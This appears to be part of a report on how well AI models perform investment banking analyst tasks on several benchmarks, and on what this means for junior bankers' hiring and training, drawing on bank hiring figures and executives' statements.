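GPT-5.4 is no longer a good guide to what AI can do. The data supplier Mercor publishes more recent standings for two tests of banking analysts' work. *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* covers APEX, which consists of 100 single requests with the source documents attached. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 73.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra (71.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 (71.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (70.3%). In the sample task, the AI model calculates a company's cost of capital from share prices and a company filing, which is only one part of a financial model.

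The other test, APEX-Agents, has 160 tasks that involve several steps and using software. The sample task is to edit an existing merger model and produce eight figures. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* ranks Gemini 3.7 Flash first, with an average score of 77.1% and fully correct work on 71.3% of tasks. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash got only 11.9% of tasks fully right. On the single requests in APEX, by contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 6 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. At least in this family of AI models, recent progress has been mainly in completing tasks that take several steps.

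But APEX-Agents is a fairly easy test of banking. Lau and colleagues point out that its banking tasks take a person about 1.4 hours on average, and only 17% of them require the AI model to produce a file. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 have much longer tasks.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 combinations of AI models and software on building 101 spreadsheets from scratch. To pass, a spreadsheet needed every answer correct and almost no breaches of quality criteria, such as keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas. The best combination passed 16% of the time. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, fewer than 60% of spreadsheets had every answer correct, regardless of quality. Most numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor judgment. In one case, the spreadsheet showed staff receiving a full month's salary twice a month.

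*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 21 private equity and investment banking assignments that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though it was statistically tied with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on BankerToolBench, but the *DeepFinance* assignments take people about five times as long, so the similar scores don't mean that AI hasn't improved since April.

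The errors that Hahn and colleagues describe are also in work that more senior bankers do. The AI models usually calculated correctly but often started from the wrong number. Better formulas would not have helped in two of the tasks. In one, about lending, the models worked out how much a company could borrow from the wrong measure of its earnings. In the other, about an acquisition, the buyer could have saved $1.25 million by choosing a different closing date. Several of the leading models noticed that the buyer had the right to choose the date, but none of them used it in any attempt.

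LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists one newer BankerToolBench score, 76.1% for MiniMax M3, which would put it 18 points above GPT-5.4. But its developer may have used different software or a different grader, so it is too early to call this a new record.

Most of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells the AI models it scores. Handshake AI and Mercor sell expert-written data, so they benefit if AI models look promising but still need experts. Mercor advertises its bankers as the way to close the gap. However, MBABench-2.0 comes mainly from researchers at Columbia Business School, and its strict pass rate is as low as one might expect from a company with Handshake AI's commercial interest.

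### Why 87.3% and 0% can both be right

GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on OpenAI's test, yet bankers rated none of its work on BankerToolBench as ready to send. This is partly because the tasks differ. OpenAI describes individual spreadsheets, whereas BankerToolBench requires the AI model to search for data and keep several files consistent. GPT-5.4's average score on BankerToolBench was only 58.1%, so it did much worse there even without the requirement that work be ready to send.

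The rest comes from comparing an average with an all-or-nothing standard. An average includes everything that is right, but a banker deciding whether to send a file cares most about its worst flaw. Suppose a financial model has to meet ten essential criteria, and an AI model meets each one 88.5% of the time, GPT-5.5's average on OpenAI's test. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.885¹⁰, or about 29%. At GPT-5.4's 87.3%, it is about 26%.

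Real failures are not independent. One wrong earnings figure can make the debt, valuation and return wrong too, so errors cluster in some files and more of the others are error-free. At the extreme, if every failure fell in the same files, 88.5% of files would be perfect. The share of perfect files also depends on the number of criteria. Lau and colleagues report that APEX-Agents typically uses fewer than three per banking task, which helps explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash's average score of 77.1% is so close to its 71.3% for fully correct work.

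With ten independent criteria, an AI model would have to meet each one about 99% of the time to get nine out of ten files completely right. Raising the average score from 88.5% to 99% would be a smaller gain than the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it would triple the share of files that a banker could send without corrections.

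## What has changed in junior bankers' work and hiring

Forecasts of AI's effect on junior bankers' jobs began as soon as Bloomberg reported on Project Mercury, though AI still can't reliably build a financial model that a banker would send out unchanged. *Sam Altman's OpenAI is coming for Wall Street's grunt workers* (Paoli, 2025) quotes the most specific forecast, from the economist Shawn DuBravac. DuBravac expected that within a year firms would "try to automate 60% to 70%" of the time analysts spend on lower-level tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, building financial models and assembling pitch decks. DuBravac also thought headcount could stay "mostly flat".

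The first part predicts only an attempt, so it is fairly easy to fulfill. eWeek's *OpenAI Aims to Replace Junior Bankers With AI* left out the word "try" and made it a prediction about results.

Whether headcount stays flat depends on what banks do with the time they save. Suppose analysts spend half of an 80-hour week on these tasks, and AI does 60% of that work, saving each analyst 24 hours a week. A bank with 100 analysts could shorten their week to 56 hours, give them about 43% more work, or do the same work with 70 analysts.

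Most experts who spoke to reporters expected junior bankers to take on more work. Ram Srinivasan, a consultant at the property company JLL, told Paoli that analysts would become "reviewers and customizers rather than builders from scratch", with each supporting more deals at once. Rob Langrick of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, told Quartz to expect "an evolution, not an elimination" of the entry-level role.

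Paoli cites a World Economic Forum report from January 2025 in which 40% of employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. In a McKinsey survey published that March, just under a third of respondents expected fewer employees in strategy and corporate finance within three years, 30% expected more and 29% expected no change.

### The products on sale

OpenAI entered this market after its rival Anthropic, which launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, three months before Project Mercury became public. In March 2026, OpenAI released a test version of ChatGPT that works inside Excel and Google Sheets. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* that it can build, analyze and update financial models there. The advertisement for a banking expert that Hale reported appeared that July, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT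 for Financial Services on 10 September.

The September product combines the GPT-6 Astra model with financial data from suppliers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), a banker can research a company, build a valuation and turn the result into a spreadsheet or pitchbook in the bank's own template. The banker can also click on a figure to see the table or passage it came from. That should make invented figures much easier to catch, though it won't reveal a formula that misuses a correct figure. Forlini writes that OpenAI showed reporters sample slides that had taken about ten minutes to produce.

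Only "eligible" financial institutions can use the product, and they have to apply to OpenAI for access. OpenAI is mainly targeting banks with tens of thousands of employees. Joseph Kim, who leads the product, assumed that banks would still have interns when he said that "a new intern on day one" would find the bank's templates already loaded.

OpenAI says its design partners, Morgan Stanley and Evercore, showed it that bankers struggled most with getting reliable data and producing good finished documents. It also says that work with partners "will inform post training", the stage at which a developer trains an AI model for particular kinds of work. By default, OpenAI does not train on banks' own data. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the articles by Nolan and Forlini mention Project Mercury. The contractors' spreadsheets may have improved these products, but OpenAI had a good reason to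 build the products anyway, since Anthropic was already selling one of its own.

Banks also buy from smaller companies. Rogo, a startup founded by former JPMorgan and Lazard bankers, sells financial modeling and other deal services. Its clients include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Davies reports in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs* that Citi apparently introduced it in November 2026. DuBravac was therefore right that banks would try.

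### What banks say they will do

In December 2025 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, said that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Jane Fraser of Citigroup has said that some jobs "will no longer be required". Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, includes both remarks, but it also says that banks are mainly introducing AI in areas such as customer service and the monitoring of transactions and trades, which have little to do with valuing companies. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) likewise reported hiring freezes only in some areas.

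Some executives do say that AI reduces the need for analysts. In *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, the unnamed head of an investment bank told Adams (2026) that banks needed fewer analysts because Claude and Rogo could do most of their tasks faster and more accurately. The claim about accuracy is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results in the previous section, at least for long assignments, but a chief executive who believes it may still cut analyst jobs.

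Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, told Bloomberg that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, while finding about 62% of their AI talent in those classes. Two-thirds is the upper limit, and the article gives no typical cut and names no bank that has made one. Consultants often hear of plans before the public does, so Patnaik may well know of real cuts. But McKinsey sells advice on AI and benefits if banks think their competitors are moving fast.

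Five months later, Davies wrote that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry, also without giving figures. Both accounts could be right if only a few banks are making deep cuts, or if the smaller classes have not started work yet.

Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, expects a much milder change, in which hiring will "contract a little" over three years, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026). Bank of America aims to keep its total headcount flat and use AI to work more efficiently, according to 董's *全球大行正“达成共识”* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

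### What the numbers show so far

Goldman's intake has barely changed. The bank took 2,500 summer interns in 2026, about 100 fewer than in 2025, and planned to bring in roughly 2,500 permanent entry-level employees in July, according to *Goldman Sachs intern acceptance rate falls below 1% for third straight year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is below the 2021 level of 3,000 or more, when banks were hiring unusually fast, but close to the pre-pandemic level. Bank of America expected 2,000 interns and 2,000 full-time recruits in June. Without an earlier figure for comparison, this shows only that the bank was still recruiting on a large scale.

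These numbers cover whole banks, so they could hide a deep cut among investment banking analysts. Goldman's recruits include people in operations and technology, and Bank of America's are spread over eight lines of business.

Banks offer many of their graduate jobs to the previous summer's interns, so Goldman probably chose much of its July 2026 class before ChatGPT for Excel existed. If the new products reduce hiring, the effect should appear in the 2027 and 2028 classes, when Solomon also expects a reduction.

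Goldman's total headcount fell by 800 in the year to the end of September 2026, according to Butcher's *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used*. That is less than 2% of its workforce of well over 40,000, and the drop does not seem to come from hiring fewer graduates. The bank grew by 1,300 people in the third quarter, when it took on up to 2,500 graduates and other entry-level recruits. Without them, it could have shrunk by as many as 1,200.

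It is also unclear whether AI caused the fall. Denis Coleman, Goldman's chief financial officer, told investors that the bank should need to spend less on staff as it grows. He attributed this to a shift towards businesses such as financing for investment funds, where revenue can rise without many more employees.

On the other hand, 2026 was a very good year for Goldman. Average pay per employee in the first nine months was 19% higher than a year earlier, and Solomon described capital markets as strong. Timothy Lee, a student who heads a business and finance society at Warwick University, told Bloomberg that banks used to hire more people when they were doing well and no longer need to. If Lee is right, AI could be keeping hiring below what a boom would once have produced, even though the number of recruits looks stable. But one student's impression is weak evidence, and Goldman had to plan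 much of its intake before it knew how good the year would be.

The clearest job cuts that a bank has linked to AI were outside dealmaking. In November 2026 the German bank Berenberg dismissed around 30 of the roughly 100 people in its equity research team, which writes about listed companies for investors. *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research* (Butcher, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bank was adjusting its teams to reflect its use of AI. A headhunter expected the change to be harder on juniors than on seniors.

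Berenberg's explanation is plausible, because research analysts also build financial models and summarize documents. But blaming AI can make ordinary cost-cutting look like progress, and 赵's *替代低价值人力资本"！华尔街AI化提速，应届毕业生与AI抢饭碗* reported that some observers suspect banks of doing this. Berenberg did not say how much of the dismissed analysts' work AI now does.

Investment banks rarely publish figures for time saved. The closest figure comes from a customer story on OpenAI's website, *Singular Bank helps bankers move fast with ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Staff at this private bank in Madrid save 60 to 90 minutes a day with an assistant that analyzes clients' portfolios and prepares for meetings. Over a five-day week, that is 5 to 7.5 hours, about a fifth to a third of the 24 hours in the example above. However, Singular's bankers manage individual clients' money rather than work on deals, and OpenAI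 has an incentive to publicize its most successful customers. An investment bank could save much more time on spreadsheets, or much less after counting the time spent checking them.

### Young workers in other jobs

National studies have so far produced different answers on whether young people in general are losing work to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared young American workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI. In August 2026 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

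The Banque de France made a similar comparison and reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other common cause. Goldman's researchers consider entry-level workers more vulnerable than others (PYMNTS, *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, 2026).

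None of these studies isolates investment banking. They group occupations by exposure, so junior bankers are counted with programmers and many other office workers, who far outnumber them. The national figures would hardly change even if every large bank cut its analyst class by two-thirds, and a 19% gap across all exposed jobs could exist without any gap in banking.

Bank hiring also depends on deal volume, which can double or halve for reasons unrelated to AI. It would be more useful to compare the number of analysts per deal at banks that adopted these tools early and at banks that waited. Banks have this data but little reason to share it.

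### Learning to check a financial model

Even if banks keep hiring, new analysts may learn less, because bankers learn to spot bad financial models through the tedious work of building them. The flawed buyout model described earlier charges interest on the original loan every year, yet it still balances and shows a plausible return. An analyst who has built a few loan schedules by hand will probably notice that the interest stays the same while the debt shrinks, but one who has only read finished spreadsheets may miss the error.

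If junior bankers no longer build many financial models themselves, the damage would show up slowly, because today's senior bankers learned by building them and can check what AI produces. In ten years, banks will promote people who started in 2026. Banks would then have fewer reliable reviewers just as they depend on AI for more of the work.

Senior people at Goldman take this seriously, even though the bank is a keen user of AI. Solomon worries less about this year's hiring figures than about junior bankers who get every answer from AI in seconds. Stenlund (2026), in *Goldman Sachs-chef varnar för dummare bankanställda*, reports a similar warning from Chris Churchman, a Goldman partner who leads a working group on AI. Churchman thinks AI could make finance more efficient while weakening the next generation's ability to think independently.

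The usual reply is that juniors will learn by reviewing instead, and will take on harder work sooner. DuBravac expected them to get more complex financial models and more quantitative analysis earlier in their careers than usual. An analyst who checks ten AI-built buyout models in the time it once took to build one can learn from more kinds of deals and mistakes, as long as someone points out the mistakes the analyst missed.

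Solomon's career lends this reply some support. As a young banker, he copied securities prices out of *The Wall Street Journal* and did the calculations by hand on graph paper. Later generations didn't have to do this, and banks still found people to lead them. DuBravac makes the same comparison with Excel. But Excel only took over the arithmetic, while AI now does the part Excel left to the analyst, which is deciding which number depends on which.

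Davies doubts that juniors will get the harder work. Client contact is limited, and senior bankers are cautious about letting newcomers speak in meetings. Davies thinks juniors are more likely to review AI's work and type "pls fix" into a chat window, instead of receiving that message from their superiors.

Adams cites the best available numbers for the optimistic view, but they support it only weakly. The consultancy PwC analysed 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States and found that the roles most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and creativity. Office jobs have probably always required more of these skills than manual jobs, so the gap may be older than AI. A job requirement also doesn't show whether the recruit has the skill or ever gets to use it.

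No comparable figure supports the pessimistic view, which rests on the judgment of experienced bankers. A bank could test it fairly cheaply by having half of its new analysts build financial models by hand for six months while the other half reviewed AI-built ones. It could then give both groups the same flawed spreadsheets and count the errors each group found.

Even a bank that is convinced of the danger may not act on it. Lichtenberg reports that about 40% of Goldman's partners joined the bank straight from university, so most came from elsewhere. Although Patnaik argues that banks cannot produce senior judgment by hiring from outside, a single bank evidently can hire people its competitors trained. It can therefore cut its own analyst class to save money now and recruit experienced bankers later. If every bank does this, there will be too few experienced bankers to recruit.
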